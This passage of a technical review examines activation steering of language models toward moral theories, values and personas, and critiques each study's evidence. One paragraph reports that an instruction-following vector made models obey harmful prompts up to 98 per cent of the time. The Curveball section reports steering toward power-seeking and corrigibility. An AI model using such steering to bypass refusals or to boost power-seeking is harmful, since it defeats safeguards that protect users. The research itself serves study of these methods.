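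A better explanation is that an instruction has its own tokens, which every word of the answer can draw on through attention at every layer. Adding a vector to the end of the prompt and to the answer doesn't supply those tokens. To test this, Xu and Sun took a prompt with the neutral instruction and replaced its last token's activation at every layer with the one it would have had under a theory's instruction. This reproduced the probabilities the model gave for the first word of the answer under that theory's instruction. But the rest of the answer hardly reflected the theory, with a specificity of 0.02 or less, and Llama gave the same answer for both theories in 9 of 16 cases.

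This is good evidence that the end of the prompt doesn't contain everything the model needs to reason as a Kantian. It doesn't rule out more elaborate steering, because the replacement didn't change the tokens of the answer. When Xu and Sun added vectors at all layers and throughout the answer, the models only repeated words.

### Earlier steering by theory

The first attempts to steer models towards named theories looked more successful. In *Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models*, Tlaie (2024) steered the small model Gemma-2B with a method called SARA, which rescales the model's activations according to how closely they resemble those for a Kantian or a utilitarian prompt. Two language models then assigned each answer to one of eight ethical schools, and steering increased the share assigned to the intended school.

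A single label per answer can't show whether steering toward one theory has also strengthened its rival. In an example from Tlaie's post *Introducing SARA*, someone discovers that a parent has committed a crime. The model recommends reporting it, both without steering and when steered toward either theory. It cites a "duty of care" when steered toward Kantianism and the "protection of human rights" when steered toward utilitarianism, although the latter is not a distinctively utilitarian reason.

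Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, developed a more precise method that lets a user request, say, 80 per cent utilitarian and 20 per cent deontological reasoning. They looked for layers where the same attention heads matter for both theories but pass information to different units of the small network that follows. Weakening the signal to one theory's units favours the other theory. From activations recorded under this intervention, they computed a utilitarian direction u and a deontological direction e for each of these layers. With a = e − u and requested weights w_U and w_D, they replace each activation h with

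h′ = h + [ln(w_D / w_U) − a·h] a / (a·a).

The new activation satisfies a·h′ = ln(w_D / w_U). With equal weights the logarithm is 0, so h′ leans towards neither theory. With 80 per cent of the weight on utilitarianism, it is ln(0.25), or about −1.39. The size and sign of the step depend on where the activation already lies along a, so the step is not a fixed offset. If the activation is already about as utilitarian as the target, the step is small or zero.

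They tested the method on 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Each model had to begin its answer with "From a", and they compared the probabilities of "utilitarianism" and "deontology" as the next word. In Llama-2-7B, the average utilitarian share was within 5 percentage points of the requested share at all eleven settings. In Vicuna, it was off by up to 14 points. Weakening the deontological units alone lowered Vicuna's utilitarian share from 81 to 61 per cent, the opposite of the intended effect.

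Because the shares of the two theories always add up to 100 per cent, this measure can't detect a rise in both kinds of reasoning. It also measures only which theory the model names. To check whether the reasons matched, Yuan and colleagues showed people 100 answers from each of two models. These raters judged that the reasons fitted the named theory in 81 per cent of Llama's answers and 85 per cent of Vicuna's. So the method usually changes the reasons along with the label, which is stronger evidence of control than the word probabilities.

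This result is compatible with Xu and Sun's. Yuan and colleagues contrast the theories with each other rather than with a neutral instruction, and they intervene at several layers. Xu and Sun tried only a simple difference between averages, mostly at one layer, so their figure of a tenth doesn't measure how well the fuller method works. Scoring the fuller method's answers separately for each theory would allow a direct comparison.

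### Rules, consequences and verdicts

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, reports that models represent the style of a moral question separately from the verdict. Half of the questions cited a rule and asked whether an act was acceptable, and half mentioned the outcomes for those involved. Shi made "acceptable" and "unacceptable" the right answer equally often in each style. Linear probes gave one direction for style and another for verdict. In three models, positions along the style direction correlated at 0.88 or more with style and at 0.03 or less with verdict.

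Separate directions may not have separate effects. When Shi added the style direction to Qwen2.5-7B, the model became more likely to answer "acceptable" to all four kinds of question, although the direction contains almost no information about the right verdict. Shi attributes this to a learned association between rules and permission, but elsewhere says that adding the direction pushes the model towards consequences, so it isn't clear which style the model associates with permission.

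Shi's best evidence for a more specific effect comes from ten scenarios in which the rule and the consequences lead to opposite verdicts. Steering raised the number of correct answers to the rule questions from 4 to 7 and left it at 8 for the consequence questions. The gain is three answers, and a general push towards "acceptable" could also produce it if the model had wrongly answered "unacceptable" to those three rule questions and was already answering "acceptable" to most of the consequence questions.

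The style direction may partly detect wording. On newly written questions, the probe identified the style 59 per cent of the time, while a simple keyword search identified it 75 per cent of the time. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, found a similar weakness in probes for five ethical frameworks, as those probes relied partly on surface features of the test questions. Shi says the experiment concerns how someone asks a question, not whether the model has adopted a moral theory. The experiment therefore shows that a direct contrast between rules and consequences yields a direction that affects verdicts, but it doesn't show that the direction makes a model reason like a Kantian or a utilitarian.

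### Vectors from prompted and unprompted answers

If vectors built from instructions mostly represent a request to apply some theory, vectors built without instructions should lack that component. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, by Jongwook Han and colleagues, compares the two kinds of vector for ten Schwartz values. To build the "intrinsic" vectors, they gave models ordinary user questions with no further instruction, and subtracted the average activation for answers that didn't express a value from the average for answers that did. They built the "prompted" vectors the same way, but first told the model that it held the value.

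In Qwen2.5-7B, both kinds of vector raised scores on a six-point values questionnaire, intrinsic vectors by an average of 1.74 points over five languages and prompted vectors by 2.21. The researchers then removed from each vector the part that lay along the other. The remainder of the intrinsic vectors raised scores by only 0.47, but the remainder of the prompted vectors still raised them by 1.62. In free-form answers, scored out of ten, the two complete vectors had nearly the same effect (0.98 and 1.04), and so did the two remainders (0.48 and 0.52). The advantage of prompted vectors therefore appears mainly when the model fills in a questionnaire.

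The difference between the prompted and intrinsic vectors was similar for all ten values, with an average cosine of 0.48. Han and colleagues suspected that this common direction made the model follow instructions in general. When they added it to a model whose prompt said it did not hold a value, the model's score for that value fell. Adding it also made models more likely to obey prompts that asked for harmful content, with success rates of up to 98 per cent over repeated attempts. A vector built by telling a model to value security may therefore also make the model more likely to follow other instructions in the prompt.

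This supports Xu and Sun's interpretation with different models, values and contrasts. It also suggests that researchers who want to steer a value without increasing obedience should build the vector from unprompted answers, even if that vector scores slightly lower on questionnaires.

### Isolating one value at a time

Values that usually occur together pose a similar problem. In *VIAS*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) studied 21 workplace values, such as confidentiality and innovation, most of which overlap in any realistic situation. They first contrasted answers that followed all the values relevant to a situation with answers that violated all of them. The resulting vectors mostly represented compliance in general, and those for different values had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.94, higher than for the two ethical theories.

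Their alternative, value-isolating activation steering, changes one value at a time. One prompt lists all the relevant values, and the other leaves out a single target, such as confidentiality. Mittal and colleagues kept a pair of answers only if a grading model judged that the first respected the target, the second did not, and both respected at least half of the other values. This lowered the average absolute cosine to 0.09 in Qwen, 0.10 in Mistral and 0.45 in Phi.

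Part of that reduction could be noise. Only 384 of about 2,965 pairs passed the checks for Qwen, or roughly 18 per value, and random errors in vectors with thousands of coordinates tend to be nearly perpendicular. Noise can't explain all of it, because Phi and Mistral kept similar numbers of pairs but had very different overlaps.

A single vector averaged from the pairs for all 21 values helped when the prompt also listed the relevant values. Phi followed every relevant value in 72.6 per cent of situations with both the vector and the prompt, up from 60.5 per cent with the prompt alone. The gains for Qwen and Mistral were 2 to 3 points and not statistically significant.

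The vectors did not control the values separately. Mittal and colleagues steered towards each value and divided the average change in that value by the average size of the changes in the others. A vector that moved its target more than the other values would give a ratio above 1. The ratios were −0.53 for Qwen, −0.14 for Mistral and 0.45 for Phi, so steering Qwen or Mistral towards a value made the model follow it less often on average. As in the example of thoroughness and disclosure, vectors at right angles can still affect each other's targets.

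## Whether one fixed vector works across moral contexts

A vector that strengthens a value on average may still weaken it in particular situations. One reason to expect this for values in particular is that the same consideration can count for an act in one situation and against it in another.

### Reasons that change sides

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy calls this view holism about reasons. In one of his examples, you have borrowed a book from someone, which is normally a reason to return it to them. If you then learn that they stole it from a library, having borrowed it from them no longer gives you any reason to return it to them. Some considerations seem to reverse. The pleasure people would get from a concert is a reason to hold it, but the pleasure a crowd would get from a public execution arguably makes the execution worse. Dancy concludes that moral thought doesn't depend on general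 principles, a position known as particularism.

Generalists, who think that morality rests on principles, can reply that such examples leave out part of the reason. The full reason for returning the book is that you borrowed it from its rightful owner, and this always counts in favour of returning it. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge instead accept that a reason for an act in one case can be a reason against it in another, but point out that a principle can state when this happens. For example, pleasure might count in favour of an act unless it is pleasure in someone's suffering.

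This debate began long before anyone steered a language model, so applying it to steering is an inference. But both sides can agree that a consideration described in one word, such as pleasure or loyalty, doesn't always favour the same verdict. Researchers usually build contrast pairs around such words. A generalist would advise them to build the pairs around a fuller description, such as loyalty to people who deserve it.

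### Where a constant offset can work

Let x be the amount of loyalty an act shows, and let the context c be 1 where loyalty counts in favour of the act and −1 where it counts against. The case for the act is then

f(x, c) = x·c.

Raising x by 1 changes f by c, so it strengthens the case by 1 in one context and weakens it by 1 in the other. Adding a constant b to the output f can't reproduce this, because it changes f by b in both contexts. Whatever b is, the result is off by at least 1 in at least one context.

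An offset at an earlier layer can succeed if that layer stores x and c as separate coordinates and later layers multiply them. Adding (1, 0) turns (x, c) into (x + 1, c), and the later layers compute

(x + 1)·c = x·c + c,

which is the right change in both contexts. A neural network can do this multiplication with two simple units. If relu(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, then

x·c = relu(x + c − 1) − relu(x − c − 1)

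when c is 1 or −1 and x is between 0 and 2. Outside that range the formula fails. With x = 3 and c = 1, it gives 3 − 1 = 2 instead of 3, so a large dose can have too little effect even when the vector points in the right direction.

The choice of layer also affects the computed vector. If x rises from 0 to 1 in one contrast pair from each context, both differences before the multiplication are (1, 0), and so is their mean. After the multiplication, the differences in f are 1 and −1, so their mean is 0. The cosines between the differences would reveal the problem, as in the earlier example of pairs that disagree.

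Whether a reversal counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the steering. In the example of the falsified safety records, the same loyalty vector pushed the model toward silence in one text and disclosure in another. That is a success if the goal was for the model to give loyalty more weight, but not if the goal was more disclosure. A test of loyalty therefore has to specify the loyal answer for each question.

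### How often steering goes the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to examine how a vector's effect varies from one input to the next. They found that some vectors produced the opposite of the intended behaviour, often for trivial reasons, such as whether the answer matching that behaviour was labelled A or B. Simple changes to the training data didn't solve the problem. Variation between inputs is therefore not in itself evidence that a concept depends on context.

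Joschka Braun looked for a geometric explanation in the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. It expands on a shorter paper by Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, and covers 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's personality, its potentially dangerous tendencies and its attitudes to subjects such as politics and ethics. For each set, Braun computed a mean-difference vector from 250 contrast pairs, added it to Llama 2 7B Chat and tested it on 500 other questions.

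On average the vectors worked, but for about a third of the questions, steering made the matching answer less likely relative to the alternative. This proportion ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across sets. At 50 per cent, a vector is no better than chance at moving the model in the right direction. The count includes even tiny shifts, so the model may have given the same answer as before to many of these questions.

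Steering worked better for sets in which the pair differences agreed more in direction. In the most steerable sets, a typical difference was about twice as long as the mean vector, compared with more than four times as long in the least steerable. If all the differences in a set have the same length, their average cosine with the mean is the mean's length divided by that length, which is about 0.5 for the most steerable sets and below 0.25 for the least. The average cosine between two differences would then be about 0.25 in the most steerable sets and about 0.06 or less in the least, so steering can work fairly well even when individual differences are far from parallel.

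Part of this relationship may come from the length of the vectors. When differences point in different directions, they partly cancel and their mean is shorter. Braun added each mean without rescaling it, so a vector from a set with poor agreement moved the activations less at the same dose. Such vectors also moved more answers the wrong way. Length explains this less easily, so it is better evidence of a problem with their direction.

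The other predictor was how clearly the activations with and without a behaviour separated along the steering vector. In the least steerable sets, the two groups overlapped along this vector, although trained linear classifiers found other directions that separated them almost completely. The classifiers' result means little, because Braun measured it on the training data, and with 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each, a linear classifier can nearly always separate any two groups.

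More data would probably not have helped much, because for most sets the vector from about 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from 500. Braun also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, with and without instructions and worked examples. Cosines between the seven vectors were as low as 0.07, yet the vectors tended to succeed and fail on the same sets of questions. Braun concludes that a constant offset is too simple for some behaviours. The behaviour might depend on context, as in x·c, but the questions might also have little in common beyond their label.

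A newer study suggests that the geometric predictors are not peculiar to one model. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six models on 38 datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance with the behaviour + total variance without it),

where v is the mean difference and each total adds up the variances of all coordinates. This ratio correlated at 0.76 with how steeply the model's preference for the matching answer rose with dose. For agreement between pairs, the correlation ranged from 0.63 to 0.82 across the models.

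They also made artificial activations in which they knew the concept's true direction. In this artificial data, the ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the computed vector matched that direction, and only weakly with the number of other active features. This supports the idea that steering fails when averaging doesn't recover the right direction. But the evidence from real models is correlational and comes entirely from multiple-choice questions. A researcher could use these measures to reject a poor loyalty vector before testing it, but a high score wouldn't show that the vector represents loyalty.

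### Moral dilemmas with one detail changed

For direct evidence about moral contexts, Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, built a dataset called Contextual MoralChoice. It has 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule. In one of them, the only way to save hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that kidnapped them. GPT-4o wrote up to three variations of each dilemma, which the researchers then reviewed:

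- Relational variations involve someone close to the person deciding, so the hostages become "your family".
- Emotional variations describe the victims' suffering vividly.
- Consequentialist variations spell out the benefit of breaking the rule or the harm it would prevent.

The researchers gave each version to 22 models 60 times, varying the form of the question and the order of the answers. Nearly all the models became more likely to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. Consequentialist details had the largest effect on average and relational details the smallest.

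In a survey of 132 people using 20 of the dilemmas, the order was reversed. Relational details increased how often people chose the rule-breaking action by 12.2 points, emotional details by 10.5 and consequentialist details by 8.3. This ranking is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap, and participants were told to follow their first intuition, which may have reduced the influence of consequences. Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas didn't necessarily respond to the changes as people did. GPT-4o Mini had the highest agreement on the originals, at 65 per cent, but its shifts correlated with people's at only 0.28 to 0.50.

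These results show that details affect moral verdicts, but not that the same reason can count for an act in one context and against it in another. Each variation adds or strengthens a reason to break the rule, and a generalist would also expect that to affect the verdict. A test of holism would have to compare cases where the same consideration could count in opposite directions, such as pleasure in giving a present and pleasure in humiliating someone.

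Sauter and Schirmer also tried to control these shifts by steering Llama-3.1-8B. For each type of detail, they computed a mean-difference vector from pairs of original and varied dilemmas, giving more weight to dilemmas where the detail had made the model more willing to break the rule. The differences for individual dilemmas had average cosines of only 0.13 to 0.20, but the averaged vectors still worked. In 32 new dilemmas that included the detail, each unit of dose raised the probability of breaking the rule by 2.2 percentage points for the consequentialist vector, 2.6 for the emotional one and 1.7 for the relational one.

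At the largest dose, 5, these slopes add about 11, 13 and 8.5 points, more than the model's average response to the relational or emotional detail itself. That dose also had a larger effect than a system prompt telling the model to emphasise the detail. A dose of −5 reduced the effect more than the prompt did for emotional and relational details, but not for consequentialist ones. Steering lowered scores on tests of general knowledge, everyday reasoning and moral judgment by 1 to 3 points.

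Sauter and Schirmer describe the result as control over sensitivity to context, but they measured it by comparing steered variations with unsteered originals. When they steered the original dilemmas in a separate check, the probability of breaking the rule rose at least as fast, by 2.5, 2.8 and 2.0 points per unit of dose. A vector left on for all inputs would steer both versions, so the table uses the fitted lines from the two experiments to calculate how many points the detail would then add.

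| Type of detail | Dose −5 | Dose 0 | Dose 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 11.0 | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| Emotional | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Relational | 7.8 | 6.3 | 4.8 |

On these figures, a positive dose makes the model more likely to break rules whether or not the detail is present, and doesn't make the detail matter more. The small declines from left to right may be noise, because the confidence intervals for the slopes overlap. If the probability of breaking the rule is p + k·d, where d is 1 when the detail is present and 0 when it isn't, greater sensitivity means a larger k. The vector mainly raises p, so it acts like an additional reason to break the rule. Changing sensitivity would require a method that multiplies the effect of the detail.

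### Switching what a model compares

People can compare the same two things in different respects, and some explanations of context effects in human similarity judgments depend on this. In *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering could switch two Gemma 2 models between comparing objects by size and by kind. They used 46 roughly round plants and artefacts. A question might ask whether an orange is more similar to a baseball, which is closer in size, or to a pumpkin, which is closer in kind.

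They compared prompting with three ways of changing activations. The prompts named the respect in which to compare things, such as size or kind, or gave worked examples. The first activation method added the mean difference between activations for size questions and for kind questions, the second copied in an activation from a prompt with 15 examples, and the third added a feature from a sparse autoencoder. All three were less accurate than prompting, by similar amounts.

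A change of respect is hard to produce by addition if the model compares things by distance. Adding the same vector v to the activations for both things, a and b, leaves the difference between them unchanged:

(a + v) − (b + v) = a − b.

Switching from comparing by kind to comparing by size means giving size differences more weight, which is a multiplication. But Studdiford and colleagues changed the activation at the last token of the question rather than steering the objects themselves, so the vector could in principle act as an instruction to compare sizes in later layers. Their result therefore doesn't show that addition can never switch the basis of comparison. Prompting may have the same advantage here as in Xu and Sun's experiments, because the model can attend to an instruction's tokens.

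Models that answered accurately did not always judge similarity as people do. The researchers used each set of judgments to place the objects on a two-dimensional map, then compared the models' maps with people's. When the prompt didn't specify the respect in which to compare the objects, the squared correlation with the human map was 0.50 for kind and 0.02 for size. No steering method, including prompting, produced a good match for size. Studdiford and colleagues suggest that people who judge size are still influenced by kind, while a prompted model can largely ignore it. The experiment used round objects, so extending this to moral comparisons is a guess, but a model told to consider only fairness might ignore loyalty more completely than a person would.

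### Changing theories within one answer

A fixed vector may also have to work across different contexts within a single answer. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) asked three models to reason about 1,200 moral scenarios in four steps. At each step, another language model divided 100 points among five ethical theories according to how much the reasoning used each one. The top-scoring theory changed between consecutive steps 55 to 58 per cent of the time, and it stayed the same throughout in only 16 to 18 per cent of answers.

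These rates are noisy estimates of how often a model changes its reasoning. A leading theory typically received only about 35 points, so a small scoring error could put another theory ahead. The prompt also made changes more likely by giving each step a different task. At the third step, which called for "multiple perspectives", utilitarianism took the lead in all three models. The models still show some consistency, because a leading theory picked at random at every step would change 80 per cent of the time and stay the same throughout in less than 1 per cent of answers.

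Human checks support the scores less than they seem to. The annotators' divisions of points had an average cosine similarity of 0.859 with the scoring model's, but this measure can be high even without real agreement. For example, giving each of the five theories 20 points yields a cosine similarity of 0.82 with a division of 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0. The annotators also rated the coherence of whole answers, and their average ratings were practically the same no matter how often the leading theory changed.

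Huang and colleagues then built a steering vector by contrasting answers that kept to one theory with answers that switched. Without steering, the consistent answers were more accurate than the others by 2.8 points in Qwen2.5-72B and by 1.3 points in Llama-3.3-70B. With steering, the gap grew to 4.0 points in Qwen and disappeared in Llama. These opposite effects are weak evidence, because each gap has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The researchers also ran the steered models at lower numerical precision than the unsteered ones, which could have caused some of the change.

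Making a model keep to one moral theory isn't necessarily an improvement either. In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models and 100 scenarios, step-by-step answers were correct 60.8 per cent of the time when the models could choose their theories, but 53.4 per cent when the prompt required a single one. Answers counted as correct if they matched existing collections of moral judgments, so the experiment doesn't show which theory is true. But a vector that pushed every step towards the same theory could also reduce agreement with those judgments, even if it worked as intended.

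## Curved paths, asymmetric similarity layers and prompting as alternatives

Adding a fixed vector moves every activation the same distance in the same direction, whatever the text is about. In 2026 several teams proposed curved paths instead, because a straight step can move an activation to a point the model never reaches on its own. Another proposal changes how a network measures similarity, so that A's similarity to B can differ from B's similarity to A. The simplest alternative is to write an instruction in the prompt instead of editing activations, and this still works best in most comparisons.

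### How a straight step goes astray

Suppose a model arranges the months on a circle of radius 1, with January at (1, 0), April at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0) and October at (0, −1). The offset from January to July is (−2, 0), and adding all of it to January gives July. Adding half of it gives (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which is equally far from all twelve months. The later layers were not trained on activations there, so the output may make little sense. A path around the circle instead passes through the months from February to June.

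The offset also fails from other starting months. Adding it to April gives (−2, 1), far outside the circle, although October is six months after April. Averaging the "six months later" offsets over all twelve months gives zero, because the offsets of opposite months, such as January and July, cancel. Rotating the circle by 180 degrees takes every month to the one six months later, which no single vector can do.

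For short steps the curve hardly matters. The straight line from January to February never gets more than 0.04 from the circle.

### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested curved paths on Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked the model questions about days, months, letters and people's ages, such as which day is four days after Monday. Their method has four steps.

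1. Record activations at layer 28, keep the 64 dimensions along which they vary most, and average them by correct answer. This gives one point for Monday, one for Tuesday and so on.
2. Fit a smooth curve through the points, closed for weekdays and months and open for letters and ages.
3. To steer from Tuesday to Friday, move along the curve from one point to the other.
4. At 50 positions on the way, replace the model's activation with the point on the curve and record the probabilities of the possible answers.

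If s(u) is the point at position u on the curve, the two kinds of path are

straight: h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t·h₁

curved: h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t·u₁),

where t runs from 0 to 1. Both paths start and end at practically the same points, so a researcher who only wants the model to answer "Friday" gains little from the curve. The difference is in between. On the curved path, the most likely answer changed from Tuesday to Wednesday, Thursday and Friday in turn. On the straight path it jumped between days that are not adjacent, and in some tasks unrelated words became more likely than any of the proper answers.

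To measure this, Wurgaft's team fitted a second curve to the model's unsteered answers and calculated how far the steered answers were from it. The distance between two sets of probabilities p and q was −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero when they are identical. The table also shows how well the distance between two activations, measured in a straight line or along the curve, correlated with the distance between the corresponding answers.

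| Task | Straying, straight path | Straying, curved path | Correlation, straight distance | Correlation, curved distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.71 | 0.999 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.36 | 0.999 |

They also worked in the opposite direction, choosing a natural sequence of answers and searching for activations that would produce it. The activations they found followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. This is good evidence that the curve matters to the model's computation, because the search optimized only for the answers, not for closeness to the curve.

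In another task, the model had to work out the layout of a 5 × 5 grid of words from a prompt that gave a long walk between neighbouring words. Moving along the fitted surface changed the model's position along one axis of the grid and hardly changed it along the other. Raising loyalty without changing fairness requires that kind of control.

A curve is much harder to fit to loyalty than to weekdays. The days have a known order, and each answer corresponds to a known point on the curve. With loyalty, we don't know in advance which loyal and disloyal texts belong next to each other, or whether the curve should close. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that ordinary steering has side effects because it assumes a flat space, but they acknowledge not testing abstract concepts such as refusal and sycophancy, which may need a different description.

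The method in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) does not require knowing the order. It trains a network to place activations so that the distances between them match the differences between the model's answers. The method reached the intended answer in all four tasks. Its paths were more natural than those of earlier methods for weekdays and months, but less natural for letters and ages, which have more possible answers.

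### Curveball steering

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, applied a curved method to behaviours closer to values, such as seeking power and accepting correction. It takes a straight step in a larger set of coordinates, which becomes a curved step in the original ones. The new coordinates come from a kernel, a formula that compares two activations x and y:

k(x, y) = (x·y + γ)ᵖ,

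where γ is a constant and p is 2 or 3. For activations with two coordinates and p = 2, this equals the dot product of longer vectors of the form

(x₁², x₂², √2·x₁x₂, √(2γ)·x₁, √(2γ)·x₂, γ).

The method keeps the main directions of variation among these longer vectors. Let φ(h) be the new coordinates of an activation h, and let ψ map them back to an approximation of h.

1. Compute φ for training activations with and without the behaviour, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1. Call it z.
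2. For each new token, compute φ(h) + αz.
3. Convert the result back to an activation and restore whatever the conversion loses:

h′ = ψ(φ(h) + αz) + [h − ψ(φ(h))].

At a dose of 0, every term except h cancels. With p = 1 there are no squares or products, so the method is ordinary straight steering.

The products could help when context reverses a consideration's effect. In the earlier example, the amount of loyalty x counted for an act when the context c was 1 and against it when c was −1. If x·c is one of the new coordinates, raising it by 1 while holding c fixed raises x in the first context and lowers it in the second. This strengthens the case for the act in both contexts, which a fixed offset to x can't do. Raval's team didn't test moral dilemmas, so this is only a possibility.

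Their direct evidence for curvature is weaker than it looks. They trained networks to compress activations, then divided the distance along the learned surface by the straight-line distance in the compressed coordinates. They treat ratios other than 1 as evidence against a flat space, but a flat surface can also produce such ratios. For example, if the compressed coordinates (z₁, z₂) represent the activation (2z₁, z₂), the surface is flat, but the ratio is 2 along the first axis and 1 along the second.

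In artificial data on spheres, straight and curved steering performed about equally well at low curvature, and curved steering did better at high curvature. The results for two small language models are mixed. The first four rows of the table show the change in the probability of the matching multiple-choice answer, in percentage points. The last four show the change in a grading model's score for free text, out of 100.

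| Behaviour | Llama 1B, straight | Llama 1B, curved | Phi 3.5 mini, straight | Phi 3.5 mini, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Corrigibility | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Sadness | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |
| Excitement | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
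| Humour | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |

The curved method outperformed straight steering in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons but only three of the eight with free text, so the abstract's claim that it "consistently outperforms" straight steering is too strong. Straight vectors changed Phi's free text by 61 to 90 points but hardly affected its multiple-choice answers. The behaviours differ, but a poorly chosen dose or layer could explain the weak multiple-choice results as easily as curvature could.

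Curved paths don't necessarily fit human values better. In the tests on Schwartz's circle, two curved methods matched it less well than plain mean differences did.

### Paths between personas

In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) mapped about 2,000 personas, such as a conflict-averse paediatrician, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each persona's point was the model's average activation over 40 questions, minus its average without a persona. They linked each point to its nearest neighbours and counted a link as longer if it ran in a direction where nearby personas rarely differ. To steer from one persona to another, they found the shortest route through the links, smoothed it and took ten points along it.

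On routes where the detour was largest relative to the straight line, switching from straight to curved paths in Llama raised the score for how consistent the intermediate personas' answers were from 0.58 to 0.72, and the score for how steadily personality traits changed along the way from 0.52 to 0.69. All the methods did about equally well where the route was nearly straight. The consistency score measures how similar 20 answers are to one another, so a repetitive model would also score well. But human raters found the dialogues from curved paths more natural too, at 3.82 out of 5 against 3.41.

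Distances along the routes also predicted which personas would behave alike. The test questions drew on six psychological theories, including moral foundations and Schwartz values. In Llama, using these distances identified the more similar of two personas 68.2 per cent of the time, compared with 62.1 per cent for straight-line distance and 50 per cent for guessing. A flat measure that weighted directions differently reached 64.3 per cent, so about a third of the gain didn't require curvature. The overall scores combine all six theories, so they don't show how much curvature matters for moral values.

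### Curved distances are still metric

Curved paths do not answer Tversky's objection, because distance along a curved surface obeys the same axioms as straight-line distance. Oozeer and colleagues describe all these paths in one framework, where a small step d has length √(dᵀGd). G is a symmetric matrix that can vary from place to place, and straight steering is the case where G is the identity matrix everywhere. A path has the same length in both directions, because reversing it changes d to −d and the two minus signs cancel. The triangle inequality also holds, because distance is the length of the shortest path, which cannot be longer than a detour through a third point.

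PersonaManifold gives each persona its own matrix, so the step between A and B might have a length of 2 by A's matrix and 5 by B's. Xu and colleagues remove this asymmetry by averaging the two lengths, which gives 3.5 in both directions. If they had used A's matrix for the step from A to B and B's for the step back, the distances would have been asymmetric, like Tversky's ratings. They mention "asymmetric effects" as a failure of straight steering, but they mean that some traits resist steering or reach a ceiling.

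Distance can depend on direction, as when walking uphill takes longer than walking down, but none of these methods uses distances of that kind. No fixed curved surface could put Cuba close to both Jamaica and Russia while keeping Jamaica and Russia far apart. Curvature and asymmetry are separate problems, since the circle of months is curved but symmetric, and a network can compute asymmetric similarity from points in a flat space.

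### Networks with Tversky's similarity built in

In *Tversky Neural Networks*, Moussa Doumbouya, Dan Jurafsky and Christopher Manning built such a network. They needed a contrast model that training could adjust gradually, which is difficult with sets because an object either has a feature or lacks it. They therefore represent features as vectors too. An object a has feature f if a·f is positive, and the size of a·f measures how strongly a has the feature. Training adjusts the features and the weights θ, α and β.

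Suppose there are two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two objects, a = (1, −1) and b = (2, 3). Object a has the first feature with strength 1. Object b has the first with strength 2 and the second with strength 3. One option in their model scores a shared feature by multiplying the two strengths, which gives 1 × 2 = 2. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2,

s(a, b) = 2 − 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

s(b, a) = 2 − 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 0 = −0.4.

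The ordinary dot product is −1 in both orders.

A fixed offset still works in this layer, and its effect is constant as long as the object neither gains nor loses a feature. Adding (1, 0) to a twice raises s(a, b) by 2 each time. Adding (0, 2) to the original a twice raises the score by 3.6 the first time, when a gains the second feature, and by 6 the second time. Tversky's theory of similarity and steering by addition can be applied to the same vectors.

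The published version of *Tversky Neural Networks* reports that these layers reduced GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, by 7.8 per cent on a standard collection of news text. According to the paper's conference poster, perplexity fell from 113 to 104, while the number of parameters fell from 124 million to 81 million. The accuracy of an image network trained from scratch to recognise bird species improved from 62.84 to 65.20 per cent, but the layers made practically no difference for handwritten digits.

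These gains may have little to do with asymmetry, because a Tversky layer can also compute functions that a single linear layer can't, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. A comparison with Tversky layers in which α must equal β would help separate the two explanations. The advantage also disappeared in one test in the preprint of *Tversky Neural Networks*, in which GPT-2 started from its released weights and used its word vectors for the output. The ordinary layer reached a perplexity of 19.99 and the Tversky layer 20.46. The trained networks did give more weight to the item's distinctive features than to those of the category it was compared with, as Tversky's theory predicts.

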